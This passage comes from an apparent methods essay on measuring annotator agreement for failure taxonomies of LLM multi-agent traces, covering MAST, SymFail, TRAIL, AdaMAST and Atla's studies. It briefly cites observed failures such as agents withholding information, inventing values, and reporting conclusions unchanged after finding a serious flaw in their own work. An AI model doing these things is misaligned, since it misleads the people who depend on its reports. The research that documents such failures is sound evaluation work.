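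*Natural categories* (1978) shows that people can waver like this without being careless. In two sessions, thirty students judged whether the item belonged to the category in 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit. They agreed with one another that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. On borderline items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. Careless annotators should waver on easy items too. If an annotator's labels are stable for most failures but unstable for categories 3 and 4, a vague boundary or missing evidence is a likelier cause than carelessness.

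When an annotator labels the same items twice, the earlier and later labels form another confusion table, and all the measures above apply to it. Valet and Mary designed their analysis for this use as well as for comparing two raters.

### Models of annotator error

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, presented a method for estimating how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the right answers. The method has since become common in data annotation.

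The guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, describes the model in two steps. Each item has a true category, drawn according to how common the categories are. Each annotator then labels the item with probabilities that depend on both the annotator and the true category. When the true category is 3, one annotator might answer "3" 90% of the time and "4" 10% of the time, while another answers "4" almost as often as "3". Given an item's true category, the model treats the annotators' labels as independent of each other.

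The EM algorithm, which fits the model, can start with majority votes as provisional answers. It estimates each annotator's error rates against those answers, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each category for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If an annotator often confuses two categories, their labels then count for less in deciding between those two. With several annotators and many items, this can work much better than a majority vote.

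Dawid and Skene's method cannot show that the taxonomy is at fault, because it assumes that every item has exactly one true category. Under that assumption, every disagreement includes at least one mistake. If a failure fits two categories equally well, the model can only assign a probability to each, as though one were right and the evidence did not settle which.

Two solutions fit the table in Case B equally well. In one, the first annotator is perfect and the second mislabels 48% of the failures in categories 3 and 4. In the other, the roles are reversed. More annotators would make the estimates better determined, and might show that everyone often confuses 3 with 4. A person could reasonably take that as a sign that the categories overlap. In the model, the confusion would still count as annotator error about a real distinction, and the output would look the same if there were no distinction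 to make.

The model also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so if they all overlook the same kind of failure, their shared omission usually counts as strong evidence that the failure is absent.

### A weak category in SymFail

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, present an annotation study in which one category did much worse than the others. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up the work, and kept the 536 runs that failed. The resulting dataset, SymFail, uses four categories adapted from MAST:

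- task-constraint violation, where the system disobeys the task's specification;
- repeated or stalled progress, which combines MAST's categories for repeated steps and for not recognising when to stop;
- unresolved runtime condition, which combines failure to ask for clarification with drifting off the task, and adds execution and context failures;
- plan-action-outcome inconsistency, where what the agent does doesn't match its reasoning.

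A run can belong to several categories. Three annotators with software backgrounds first practised on examples with reference labels. They then independently marked every category that applied, chose a primary one, and picked the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error. A fourth person, who could overrule all three, read the trace and their annotations and wrote the final version. Luan and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa from only the three original annotations.

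| Category | Kappa | Runs on which the three annotators split | Runs with the label in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | 0.696 | 49 | 439 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 | 167 | 288 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 0.718 | 111 | 289 |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | 0.688 | 93 | 466 |

All three annotators chose the same step in 74% of runs and the same set of categories in 52%. Kappa for the primary category was 0.622, but this is hard to interpret because, combined with the reported raw agreement of 90%, it implies that one category dominated the annotators' choices. The most common primary category in the final version covers only 38% of runs. The kappas in the table are better evidence.

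Repeated or stalled progress is the weak category. The 95% confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0.306 to 0.440, and none of the other three intervals goes below 0.617. Rarity doesn't explain the gap, because task-constraint violation had a more lopsided split and still reached a kappa of 0.696. The kappa and raw agreement imply that annotators marked repeated or stalled progress in about 21% of their judgements and task-constraint violation in about 89%.

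Luan and colleagues blame the category's boundary, partly because the adjudicator added 123 labels that no annotator had chosen, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress. They therefore wrote a rule that the label requires repeated or equivalent behaviour after the trace shows that the current plan cannot succeed. A first failure, one justified retry, or a retry with new information does not count. If something remains unresolved but the agent doesn't repeat itself, the run belongs under "unresolved runtime condition".

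An unclear boundary is plausible, particularly since *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that agents often repeat themselves in successful runs. Without a rule for how much repetition counts as a failure, annotators will probably set different limits.

The 86 added labels are weaker evidence for this reading than they appear. All three annotators had left the category out of those runs, so the runs count as agreement in kappa. The low kappa comes from the 167 runs where the annotators disagreed with one another. The 86 labels show that the annotators jointly differed from the adjudicator. The annotators may have shared a high threshold and marked only blatant loops. They may also have overlooked the category after marking others, since the average run has 2.77 categories in the final version. Alternatively, the adjudicator may have applied the label too generously. In the final version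 54% of runs have the label, compared with 21% of the annotators' judgements, while no other category's share changed by more than about 12 percentage points.

The new rule also makes the wrong correction for those 86 runs. It mostly covers when to withhold the label, but the adjudicator used the label more widely than the annotators had. Annotators who follow the rule may well agree with each other more often, but their labels could differ more from the final version.

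Under the rule, the neighbouring category is unresolved runtime condition, and the evidence that annotators confused it with repeated or stalled progress is mixed. If they had only been swapping the two, both kappas should be low, as they are for categories 3 and 4 in case B, but unresolved runtime condition has the highest kappa of the four. Annotators still split on it in 111 runs, so swaps could account for up to two thirds of the 167 splits over repeated or stalled progress. In at least 56 runs, they agreed about unresolved runtime condition and differed only over repeated or stalled progress. Luan and colleagues have released the original labels, so anyone could count the actual swaps.

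Combining two MAST modes in one category may have contributed to the disagreement, if some annotators looked for repetition and missed agents that had only stopped making progress. But the "unresolved runtime condition" category is just as mixed, and annotators agreed on it more than on any other category.

An unclear threshold is still the most likely reason the annotators disagreed. The study cannot confirm this, because Luan and colleagues report no relabelling under the new rule. To test it fairly, the original annotators could first relabel some of the 86 runs blind under the old guidance, to show how many omissions they would correct on a second look. New annotators could then label a fresh sample with and without the rule.

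The adjudicator also overruled unanimous annotators on task-constraint violation, a category with a respectable kappa. Of the 69 labels the adjudicator removed, 16 were in this category and had the support of all three annotators. In 100 of the 536 runs, the complete final annotation matched none of the three originals. Either the annotators shared mistakes that no agreement coefficient could detect, or the adjudicator made the labels worse in those places. One person made all these decisions after seeing the other annotations, and Luan and colleagues leave broader independent relabelling to future work.

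### Are categories about thinking harder to apply?

Two studies from 2026 give figures for each category, but their results differ on whether categories that concern an agent's thinking, such as "reasoning" or "reflection", cause more trouble than categories that describe visible actions.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 947,383 steps of agent traces with ten kinds of activity in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. These were ordinary activities as well as possible sources of failure. To check the model, they compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight traces. Kappa was 0.30 over all the labelling decisions together. It was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.25 for executing, 0.24 for deciding, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning, −0.06 for reflection and −0.16 for evaluation.

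The best and worst results fit the expectation. The model labelled five steps as retrieval, and four of them were among the 11 that the person labelled that way. The two never marked the same step as evaluation or reflection. The results in between don't follow the pattern. Executing, the most visible activity, scored about the same as deciding. Memory scored zero because the person found it in 13 steps and the model in none, which looks more like a different understanding of the word than random error.

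With so few steps, one or two labels can change these kappas considerably. Only one annotator was human, so the figures cannot show whether two people would have had the same difficulty, since a model may be bad at applying a category that people find clear.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among human experts. Two agents each received a different half of the information needed to solve a puzzle, then discussed it. Four experts answered four yes-or-no questions about each of 100 conversations, without knowing which models had taken part or how well they had scored. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.694 on whether an agent had combined both halves before proposing the decisive step, 0.650 on whether either agent had asked the other a specific factual question, and 0.567 on whether the receiving agent had reworked the answer before the conversation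 ended. It was lowest, at 0.398, on whether every claim could be traced to information the agents had been given.

That last question requires no guess about what an agent was thinking, because an annotator can check each claim against the two halves of the puzzle. Sun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of finding every invented value in a long conversation, which they describe as sensitive to the annotator's threshold. Some of the disagreement may be oversight. An annotator needs to find only one example to answer the question about asking for information, but missing a single invented value is enough to get the question about tracing claims wrong.

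Sun and colleagues' automated judge agreed with the experts' majority vote on the tracing question at a kappa of 0.707, well above the experts' agreement with one another. The researchers suggest that the vote evens out differences in individual thresholds. It would also even out scattered oversights, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the experts disagreed because the question was vague or because answering it was tiring. Asking them to trace the same claims again, one by one, would help distinguish these explanations.

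In SymFail, annotators were least consistent on the category for repetition and stalling, which leave visible evidence, and much more consistent on the one that compares an agent's reasoning with its actions. SymFail therefore also doesn't support the idea that categories about thinking are the main problem. However, even its reasoning category requires evidence in the trace, such as a written plan that the next action contradicts. Categories about thinking may cause less disagreement when the codebook ties them to such evidence. Annotators may disagree more about visible behaviour when they must decide how much of it is too much.

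## Revising the categories until annotators agree

A team that finds a weak category usually rewrites it, labels new traces and repeats the cycle until kappa is high. MAST was developed this way, and its annotators' kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.92 after one revision. The revision probably fixed real faults in the categories, but by then the annotators had also discussed their disagreements at length, so the rise doesn't prove that the first categories were faulty and the new ones sound.

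### The usual procedure

Annotators begin without categories, reading traces and describing each failure in their own words, which qualitative researchers call open coding. They then compare their notes, group those that describe the same behaviour, and give each group a name and a definition. They stop when they find no new kinds of failure in new traces, a point called theoretical saturation. For MAST, six experts worked through 150 traces from five multi-agent systems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them.

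Nobody can calculate agreement while annotators are inventing labels instead of choosing from a list. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of software that connects models to tools, gives this reason for reporting no agreement on the 407 issue reports behind its taxonomy. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.94 that it reports is for an earlier decision about which clusters of issues concerned the protocol, but readers could easily mistake it for agreement on the fault categories.

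It takes far more traces to find every fine category than every broad one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this by drawing samples of different sizes from the traces of 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 traces contained every broad category but only 80.8% of the 26 fine ones. Samples of 500 contained 95.4% of the fine categories, and some were so rare that even samples of 2,000 did not always include them.

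Several annotators independently label the same few traces using a draft list of categories. The team calculates kappa, and the annotators discuss their disagreements. They may redefine a category, merge two, split one, add a missing one or delete one that nobody can apply. Then they label a new set of traces with the revised list.

The team has to calculate kappa before this discussion because the discussion itself produces agreement. Three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) named the agent and the step responsible for each failed run. Krippendorff's alpha for their independent labels was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. They then discussed the uncertain traces until all three accepted the same answer, so their final labels agree perfectly.

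When kappa rises after a definition is rewritten, annotators can probably draw a distinction that they couldn't draw before. But after categories are merged or deleted, kappa may rise only because annotators no longer have to draw the distinction. Revising until annotators agree is also a poor way to find missing categories, since annotators can agree perfectly that none of the listed ones applies. Li and colleagues judged that MAST could not express 39 of 50 randomly sampled failures.

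### How MAST reached 0.88

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues sort MAST's 14 failure modes into three groups. The percentages below are shares of all the failures a language model found when it applied the finished list to 1,642 traces.

| Group | Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification | Breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
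| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Repeats completed steps unnecessarily | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Drops recent context and reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | Restarts a dialogue without good reason | 2.2% |
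| | Failure to ask for clarification | Acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | Keeps back something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | Disregards a recommendation or correction | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
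| Task verification | Premature termination | Stops before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skips some or all checks of the result | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Checks the result, but wrongly | 9.1% |

Three annotators tested the draft list in three rounds, each with five traces drawn at random from the original pool. They discussed their disagreements and revised the list as they went. In a further round, annotators applied the finished list to OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that had not been used to build it.

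| Round | Traces | Modes on the list | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Unseen systems | about 6 | 14 | 0.79 |

An early version of the paper gave the kappa for each of the first three rounds (0.24, 0.92 and 0.84). The latest version, from October 2025, gives only 0.88, which Cemri and colleagues describe as the average of the final rounds and which matches the mean of the second and third. Leaving out the first round is reasonable, because the team had replaced the list used in it. But the introduction says that the annotators labelled 15 traces until they reached 0.88, so a reader could miss that the figure is based on only ten of them.

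The 0.88 figure also appears to describe a 17-mode draft rather than the published list. The numbers of modes in the table come from the human labels that the team released, in which the list shrinks from 18 modes to 17 and finally to 14. If so, the only human agreement figure for the finished taxonomy is 0.79. The paper reports 21 traces with human labels, which leaves about six for the last round.

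### The case for a repaired scheme

The jump in kappa from 0.24 to 0.92 is persuasive evidence that the categories caused the early disagreement, because the same three experts labelled the same number of traces from the same pool in each round. If agreement had been low because the traces lacked evidence, it should have stayed low in the second round, since those traces came from the same systems and recorded the same kinds of information. Differences in perspective would also have persisted, because by definition they survive review. The annotators might have been careless in the first round and tried harder in the second, but that much carelessness would be surprising in experts who had volunteered many hours to the project.

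The remaining explanation is the categories, which the annotators had rewritten between the two rounds to remove the ambiguities they had just found. Agreement then stayed high in a third round and fell only slightly on unfamiliar systems. On this reading, the fault was in the first category scheme, and the annotators found and repaired it in their discussion after round 1.

### What else could have raised kappa

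The annotators may have learned one another's habits. They spent about ten hours resolving disagreements over the three rounds, or roughly 40 minutes per trace. That is plenty of time to settle on unwritten conventions, such as how many identical calls an agent may make before the repetition counts as a failure. MAST defines step repetition as the "unnecessary" repetition of completed steps but doesn't specify how much repetition is necessary. If the three annotators applied this definition consistently, they were probably relying on more than its wording.

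Cemri and colleagues took two sound precautions that address doubts of this kind, and many teams take neither. They used fresh traces in every round, so nobody could score well by remembering the labels the group had settled on. They also tested the list on new systems, which makes it unlikely that the definitions fit only the five systems they came from. But these precautions don't address the worry about habits, because an annotator carries a habit to any trace from any system. The paper does not report that new annotators took part in either check.

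The team could also have raised kappa by dropping the categories that were hardest to apply. It excluded efficiency failures by design, and annotators would probably have found these difficult, because they would have had to judge how many steps a competent agent needs. In the study by Jia and colleagues, a model and a human gave the same score least often on efficiency. A high kappa on a list without an efficiency category is of little use to a developer whose main problem is wasted computing time.

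However, deletion probably did not cause most of the jump. The list had a net loss of only one mode between rounds 1 and 2. If each annotator answered yes to a fifth of the 90 questions in round 1, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that two annotators disagreed on about 22 of them. Deleting a mode on which they disagreed in all five traces would still leave kappa below 0.4. Changes to the list could explain more of the jump if the team removed several difficult modes and added easier ones in their place.

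The rounds were also very small. If annotators judge all 14 modes on five traces, each makes 70 yes-or-no decisions, or slightly more with the longer drafts. If they again answer yes a fifth of the time, two annotators would disagree on about 17 of the 70 at a kappa of 0.24, on four at 0.84 and on two at 0.92. The difference between the second and third rounds could come down to two decisions. The gap between the first and second rounds is much larger. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.55 for round 1 and from about 0.80 to 1 for round 2. These intervals are too narrow, because five easy traces in round 2 would raise agreement on all the decisions at once. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

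Small rounds are a bigger problem for rare modes. When the model annotator labelled 400 traces from systems running on open models, it found information withholding in two. At that rate, ten traces would include a case only about 5% of the time. In rounds 2 and 3, the annotators could have agreed that the mode was absent from every trace without ever having to recognise a case of it. With more data, a team can report a kappa for each category. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) had two experts label the same 330 cases of failed collaboration between medical agents. Their kappas averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.65 for reasoning distorted by deference to authority to 0.88 for a wrong consensus that suppressed a correct minority view.

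The stopping rule also biases the result. Cemri and colleagues revised the list until agreement was high, and teams that do this often stop after a round in which agreement was high partly by chance. Agreement later fell to 0.84 and then 0.79, which fits that pattern, although a handful of decisions could account for the decline and the last round used unfamiliar systems. The headline average includes round 2, the figure most likely to overstate agreement. Round 3 gives a better estimate for the draft list on familiar systems.

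### Five rounds on research agents

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a taxonomy developed through a similar process on a larger scale. Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks, which produced 800 traces. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns in four groups. Three experts independently labelled a sample of 50 traces against the full list, then added, merged or clarified patterns until they reached consensus. After five rounds, kappa was 0.85.

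That figure may be based on far more evidence than MAST's. Someone who judges 45 patterns on 50 traces makes 2,250 decisions, about 32 times as many as in a five-trace MAST round. But Fei and colleagues do not report whether each round used new traces. If the experts relabelled the same 50, some of the 0.85 would reflect their memory of earlier discussions. If they divided the sample into five sets of ten, each expert made only 450 decisions in the last round. The paper gives no kappa for the first four rounds, so readers cannot tell how much the revisions improved agreement.

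Even after agreement reached 0.85, Fei and colleagues marked one group in their taxonomy, "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability", as lower-confidence because its 13 patterns often require a judgement about the agent's reasoning. These patterns include shallow searching, superficial self-review and failure to change a plan that isn't working. The group accounts for 27.6% of all the failures found and includes the most common pattern in the study, in which the agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and then reports its conclusion unchanged. This pattern appeared in 82.5% of traces.

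Their caution is sensible, but without a kappa for each group, readers cannot tell how much to trust these counts. The most common pattern may be more reliable than the rest of its group, because an annotator can check it by comparing the agent's review with its conclusion. "Skeptical reasoning deficit" gives annotators nothing as definite to look for. Two patterns outside the group appeared only once and three times in 800 traces. A sample of 50 would probably contain neither, so the 0.85 is no evidence that annotators can recognise them.

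Fei and colleagues guarded against gaps in their list of failure patterns by including a "none fits" option when a model assigned failures to patterns. They tracked how often the model selected it, added patterns when the same unlabelled behaviour recurred, and froze the list when no new candidates appeared. A kappa calculated only on the existing categories would not have revealed the missing patterns.

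### Testing the codebook on new annotators

The revised codebook should help people who took no part in writing it if it caused the improvement in agreement, but not if the improvement came from the original annotators' shared habits. A team can test this by comparing how two groups label the same fresh traces. The first group is new annotators who receive the revised codebook, including its examples and boundary rules, but have no contact with the people who wrote it. The second is trained annotators who have discussed traces for as long as the original team did but still use the old categories.

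| Main reason for the rise in kappa | New annotators, revised codebook | Trained annotators, old categories |
|---|---|---|
| The revision repaired the categories | High agreement | Low agreement |
| The annotators learned each other's habits | Low agreement | High agreement |

If both groups agree well, either a better codebook and long practice are each enough to produce agreement, or the traces were easy. Testing a third group of new annotators with the old categories would help distinguish these explanations, because that group should also agree well if the traces were easy. If neither of the first two groups agrees well, the revised codebook probably works only for people who helped write it.

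The comparison needs safeguards against the other explanations. The team should compare agreement only on distinctions that appear in both lists, because otherwise it could pass the test by deleting the difficult ones. It should also fix the number of traces in advance, so that it cannot stop as soon as it gets a good result. MAST's own annotators could not join the group that uses the old categories, because they already know the revised ones. A new project could split its annotators into two teams at the start and let only one of them change the codebook.

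None of this would take especially long. With 14 modes, about 30 traces would give a kappa of 0.6 a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.1, again assuming that annotators answer yes a fifth of the time. At the speed of Barke and colleagues' annotators, each person would work for 10 to 12 hours, about as long as the MAST annotators spent resolving their disagreements. For rare modes, the team would need to add traces that seem likely to contain them.

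Existing studies have carried out parts of this test. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) kept the same panel of model annotators and changed only the categories, which raised kappa against expert labels from 0.516 to 0.682. MAST's model annotator, OpenAI's o1, is closer to a newcomer because it took no part in the team's discussions. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.58 when Cemri and colleagues gave it the definitions without worked examples, and 0.77 when they added examples from the human annotators. The examples evidently gave guidance that the definitions lacked, so anyone who adopts MAST should use both. But o1 may have misapplied definitions that a person would find clear, so it is uncertain how much of the disagreement without examples was due to the codebook.

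With SymFail, Luan and colleagues came closest to running this test with people, because their annotators had no reported part in creating MAST. Agreement on even their best category (kappa 0.718) was lower than the 0.79 that MAST's annotators reached on unseen systems. The comparison is loose because Luan and colleagues merged several failure modes, wrote their own guidance and used different tasks. Agreement was lowest on the category that includes step repetition, for which MAST's own annotators may have relied on an unwritten convention.

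## Keeping the annotators and changing the labelling task

A team can also look for the cause of disagreement by giving the same annotators a different task on the same traces. If the annotators agree on one question about a failure but not on another, carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because careless annotators should do badly on both.

Suppose two annotators agree on every trace they read properly and both guess on the rest, choosing each category as often as it occurs in the data. Kappa then equals the share of traces on which they did not guess, regardless of how many categories there are. In case A above, annotators who guessed on 64 of 200 failures had a kappa of 0.68, which is 136/200. If carelessness were the only cause of disagreement, kappa would be roughly the same for every question about the same traces. A team can check this only if it has asked more than one question.

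Two other explanations remain. Annotators may put less effort into the more tedious task, such as choosing from a long list of definitions. The traces may also contain enough evidence for one question but not for the other. In the failed room booking, the trace shows which call failed but not why, so annotators could all agree on the step and still disagree about the cause, even with well-defined categories.

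### Marking errors, naming them and describing them

Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind. Atla, which builds tools for evaluating agents, had expert annotators review about 50 failed traces containing roughly 700 steps. The traces came from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. In one version of the task, annotators marked each faulty step and critiqued it in their own words. In the other, they marked the steps and chose an error type from a fixed taxonomy.

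| What Atla compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Which steps were faulty | 0.865 |
| Error type, chosen from the fixed taxonomy | 0.094 |
| Free-text critiques, sorted into categories afterwards | 0.759 |

If guessing were the only cause of disagreement, annotators would have had to guess on about 14% of the judgements about location and 91% of those about type. Atla also found that annotators wrote similar critiques even when they chose different types. For example, two annotators might both write that the agent kept resending a failed booking call, but one might label this a tool error and the other a workflow error. This counts against the two remaining explanations, that annotators lacked the evidence to say what went wrong or hadn't bothered to work it out, because in either case their critiques should have differed as much as their labels.

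Atla's earlier work suggests how the fixed taxonomy could have caused this. *Identifying & auto-correcting agent failures* (Nina, 2025) sorted tau-bench errors into workflow errors, tool errors and user interaction errors, such as giving a customer wrong information. Atla's *AI agent failures in DA-Code* (2025) extended the list to data-science tasks by adding reasoning errors, including "hallucinated information". An agent that invents a refund amount and tells it to the customer fits both "wrong information", which describes where the error appeared, and "hallucinated information", which describes how it arose. The October post does not specify which version of the list the annotators used, so this explanation is a guess.

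The post also omits the number of annotators and the number of categories. Its remark about critiques and labels implies that the same people did both versions of the task, but it doesn't say so outright. The type figure probably covers only the steps that annotators marked as faulty. If the steps they all considered fine had counted as matches, alpha would have been well above 0.094 even if they had never chosen the same type. The sample behind the most striking number would then be smaller than 700, perhaps much smaller. Atla also has a commercial interest in the result, because its product writes free-text critiques.

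The tasks also differ in how often annotators would agree by chance, so the same alpha can correspond to very different rates of raw agreement. With ten equally common error types, an alpha of 0.094 means that annotators matched on about 18% of errors. With two types, one covering 90% of errors, the same alpha would mean they matched on 84%. Such a skewed split is unlikely here, because Atla had found that tau-bench errors were spread fairly evenly across its three groups.

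The 0.759 is harder to interpret, because Atla changed both the categories and who applied them. The post does not say whether a person, a model or a clustering program sorted the critiques. If one sorter handled everyone's critiques, differences in how the annotators understood the categories could no longer lower alpha. Critiques of the same step also tend to mention the same tool and customer request, so a clustering program could group them by subject matter. Atla uses such a program in the next stage of its method.

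In a fairer test, two sorters would each see only one annotator's critiques and sort them using both the old taxonomy and the new categories. If the sorters agreed with each other only when using the new categories, the old taxonomy would be at fault. If they agreed when using either one, the annotators' difficulty would have come from the way they had to do the task.

The post also reports a task that avoids the sorting problem, in which annotators judged whether a model's critiques of new traces were correct. They endorsed 88.5% of the locations it flagged and 64.3% of its critiques, and their alpha for these judgements was 0.782. People seem able to agree about what went wrong when they have a specific description to accept or reject, although reading the same description may also draw them towards the same answer.

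High agreement on location may be partly due to the traces Atla chose. Sashank (2025), in *Why Deep Research Agents Fail*, reports an alpha of 0.8 for web research agents, but only for the step after which the agent could no longer recover. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three computer science students mark every faulty step in 50 failed traces. Their kappa was only 0.538, even though they had to cite evidence for each error. When they then judged whether errors had been repaired, persisted or never mattered, their kappa was 0.378.

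### Three questions about the same mistake

Qi and colleagues also report a larger study, and they describe its annotation more fully than Atla's post does. They recruited 20 annotators and assigned three to each of 486 failed traces, 400 from tau2-bench (customer-service tasks) and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro (programming tasks). Annotators picked the step responsible for the failure. They also judged whether the mistake arose in planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification, and whether it contradicted the task instructions, something earlier in the trace, or something in the same step. The table gives Fleiss' kappa and, in brackets, the share of annotator pairs who agreed.

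| Question | Customer service | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Which step was responsible? | 0.91 (91.2%) | 0.67 (66.7%) |
| In which phase did the mistake arise? | 0.73 (84.0%) | 0.42 (61.8%) |
| What did it contradict? | 0.41 (68.9%) | 0.38 (52.4%) |

On the customer-service traces, pairs of annotators chose different steps about 9% of the time, but disagreed about what the mistake contradicted 31% of the time. So at least 22% of pairs chose the same step but disagreed about what the mistake contradicted. The number of options does not explain this, because the phase question has five categories and the contradiction question has only three.

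The disagreement is probably over one boundary, between contradicting the instructions and contradicting the earlier trace. These two categories make up 98.7% of the final customer-service labels. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent offers to upgrade only one of a customer's two flights, although its instructions require every flight in a booking to have the same cabin class. This contradicts the instructions. If the agent had also read the rule in a tool's reply, the offer would contradict the earlier trace as well, and annotators would need a rule for choosing between the two categories.

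The annotators could see labels suggested by three models, which may have raised agreement on the step. One model's choice matched the final label in 76.8% of the customer-service traces. This weakens the comparison between the step and the other two questions more than it weakens the comparison between phase and contradiction. Luan and colleagues report that the SymFail annotators also agreed more on one question than another, with a kappa of 0.81 for the type of event where the failure arose and 0.62 for its primary category.

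### Replacing TRAIL's categories

A team can also keep the annotators and the question and replace only the list of categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* reports a test of this, using model annotators and the expert labels in TRAIL.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) built *TRAIL* from 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software bugs. Four annotators with software engineering experience marked 841 errors and sorted them into 20 categories. Eight categories cover reasoning, four cover planning and coordination, and eight cover system execution problems such as rate limits and timeouts.

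Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement as high, based on reviews of finished annotations rather than comparisons of independent labels. Reviewers changed 5.3% of the steps in a sample of research traces and 5.6% in a sample of coding traces. These rates look low because most steps contain no error. If every change concerned a faulty step and the samples were typical, reviewers revised about 14% of the faulty steps in research traces and 30% in coding traces. "Resource Abuse", the category for repeated tool calls, accounted for a fifth of the changes to research traces and a third of those to coding traces.

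*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* introduces AdaMAST, a method that derives failure categories from the traces of the system they will describe, without anyone writing categories or labelling traces by hand. A language model examines a sample of traces to identify what the task involves and which roles the agents play. It then proposes three groups of categories, covering failures of the whole system, of particular roles, and of subject knowledge. Later steps remove duplicates and check for gaps. Across 203 runs of this procedure, the median list shrank from 24 categories to 20.

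Four model annotators then test the list on five traces that the program held back. They look for errors independently, keep those that at least two of them found, assign categories and discuss their choices for up to two rounds. The program accepts the list if their average kappa reaches 0.75 and the categories cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for at most five rounds.

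The annotators write down their conventions in a shared, growing record of decision rules and examples. But the procedure, like MAST's, uses small rounds and stops as soon as agreement is high. It also calculates kappa only for broad areas of failure, so a list of categories can pass even if annotators confuse the categories within an area. The paper acknowledges that passing shows only that annotators can apply the categories consistently, so it also compares the categories with TRAIL's expert labels.

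A panel of four models labelled TRAIL's 117 research traces twice, once with TRAIL's own categories and once with 29 categories that AdaMAST had induced without using the expert labels. With the same models and prompts, switching to the induced categories raised kappa between the panel and the experts from 0.516 to 0.682. This is surprising because the experts had used TRAIL's categories, which should have given those categories an advantage.

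The experts' labels do not use the induced categories, so a judging step matched 28 of the 29 induced categories to their nearest TRAIL category. The comparison then used only TRAIL's three areas, so a model was not penalised for confusing two kinds of reasoning error. A model may even have received credit without finding the same error as the experts, because the score appears to compare which areas occur in each trace, and TRAIL's traces contain more than five errors on average.

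This scoring method may have favoured the induced list. System execution errors are rare in TRAIL, but eight of its 20 categories cover them. At least 22 of the 29 induced categories correspond to reasoning or planning categories. For the 0.682 figure, a label counted if even one of the four models chose it. If the same rule applied to TRAIL's list, as the matched design implies, the models had more chances with that list to report a system error that the experts had not found. The induced list could then score higher even if its categories were no clearer.

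The induced list's score also depends heavily on that rule. Kappa fell to 0.500 when the rule required two of the four models to choose a label, and to 0.307 when it required three. The paper gives no corresponding figures for TRAIL's list, so readers cannot tell whether the induced list would still score higher under a stricter rule.

Changing the procedure also made a large difference. With the induced categories, requiring the models to cite evidence and discuss their labels in one round raised kappa from 0.500 to 0.725 under the two-vote rule, and from 0.682 to 0.761 under the one-vote rule. The poor agreement under the original prompts was therefore partly due to the labelling procedure.

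The results are much weaker on TRAIL's 20 fine-grained categories than on the three areas. The panel's kappa with the experts is about 0.34, and the paper again gives no figure for TRAIL's own list. After discussion, individual models had kappas of 0.30 to 0.33 with the experts and 0.59 to 0.79 with one another, so they evidently shared interpretations that the experts did not.

The test therefore supports only the claim that these models could identify broad areas of failure better with the induced list. A developer deciding what to repair needs the finer categories, and the paper does not show that annotators can distinguish the induced ones more easily. One of the four models on the panel, GPT-5.4-mini, had also generated the induced list, and the list may be easier for models to follow than for people. Having two people independently label the same traces with each list would address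 both problems. Comparing their labels with each other would also remove the need to translate the categories.

### Changing the traces

If annotators agree on traces from one source but not another, the difference might come from the traces themselves. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Annotrace, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,821 runs from six environments. Kappa for failure mode ranged from 0.230 to 0.641.

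| Environment | Average steps | Failure modes on the list | Agreement on location (F1) | Kappa for failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (grid navigation) | 106.8 | 9 | 0.525 | 0.230 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 95.8 | 6 | 0.645 | 0.297 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 44.2 | 9 | 0.732 | 0.403 |
| Group travel planning | 6.5 | 4 | 0.533 | 0.433 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 82.9 | 15 | 0.506 | 0.525 |
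| Bundled web shopping | 6.0 | 7 | 0.714 | 0.641 |

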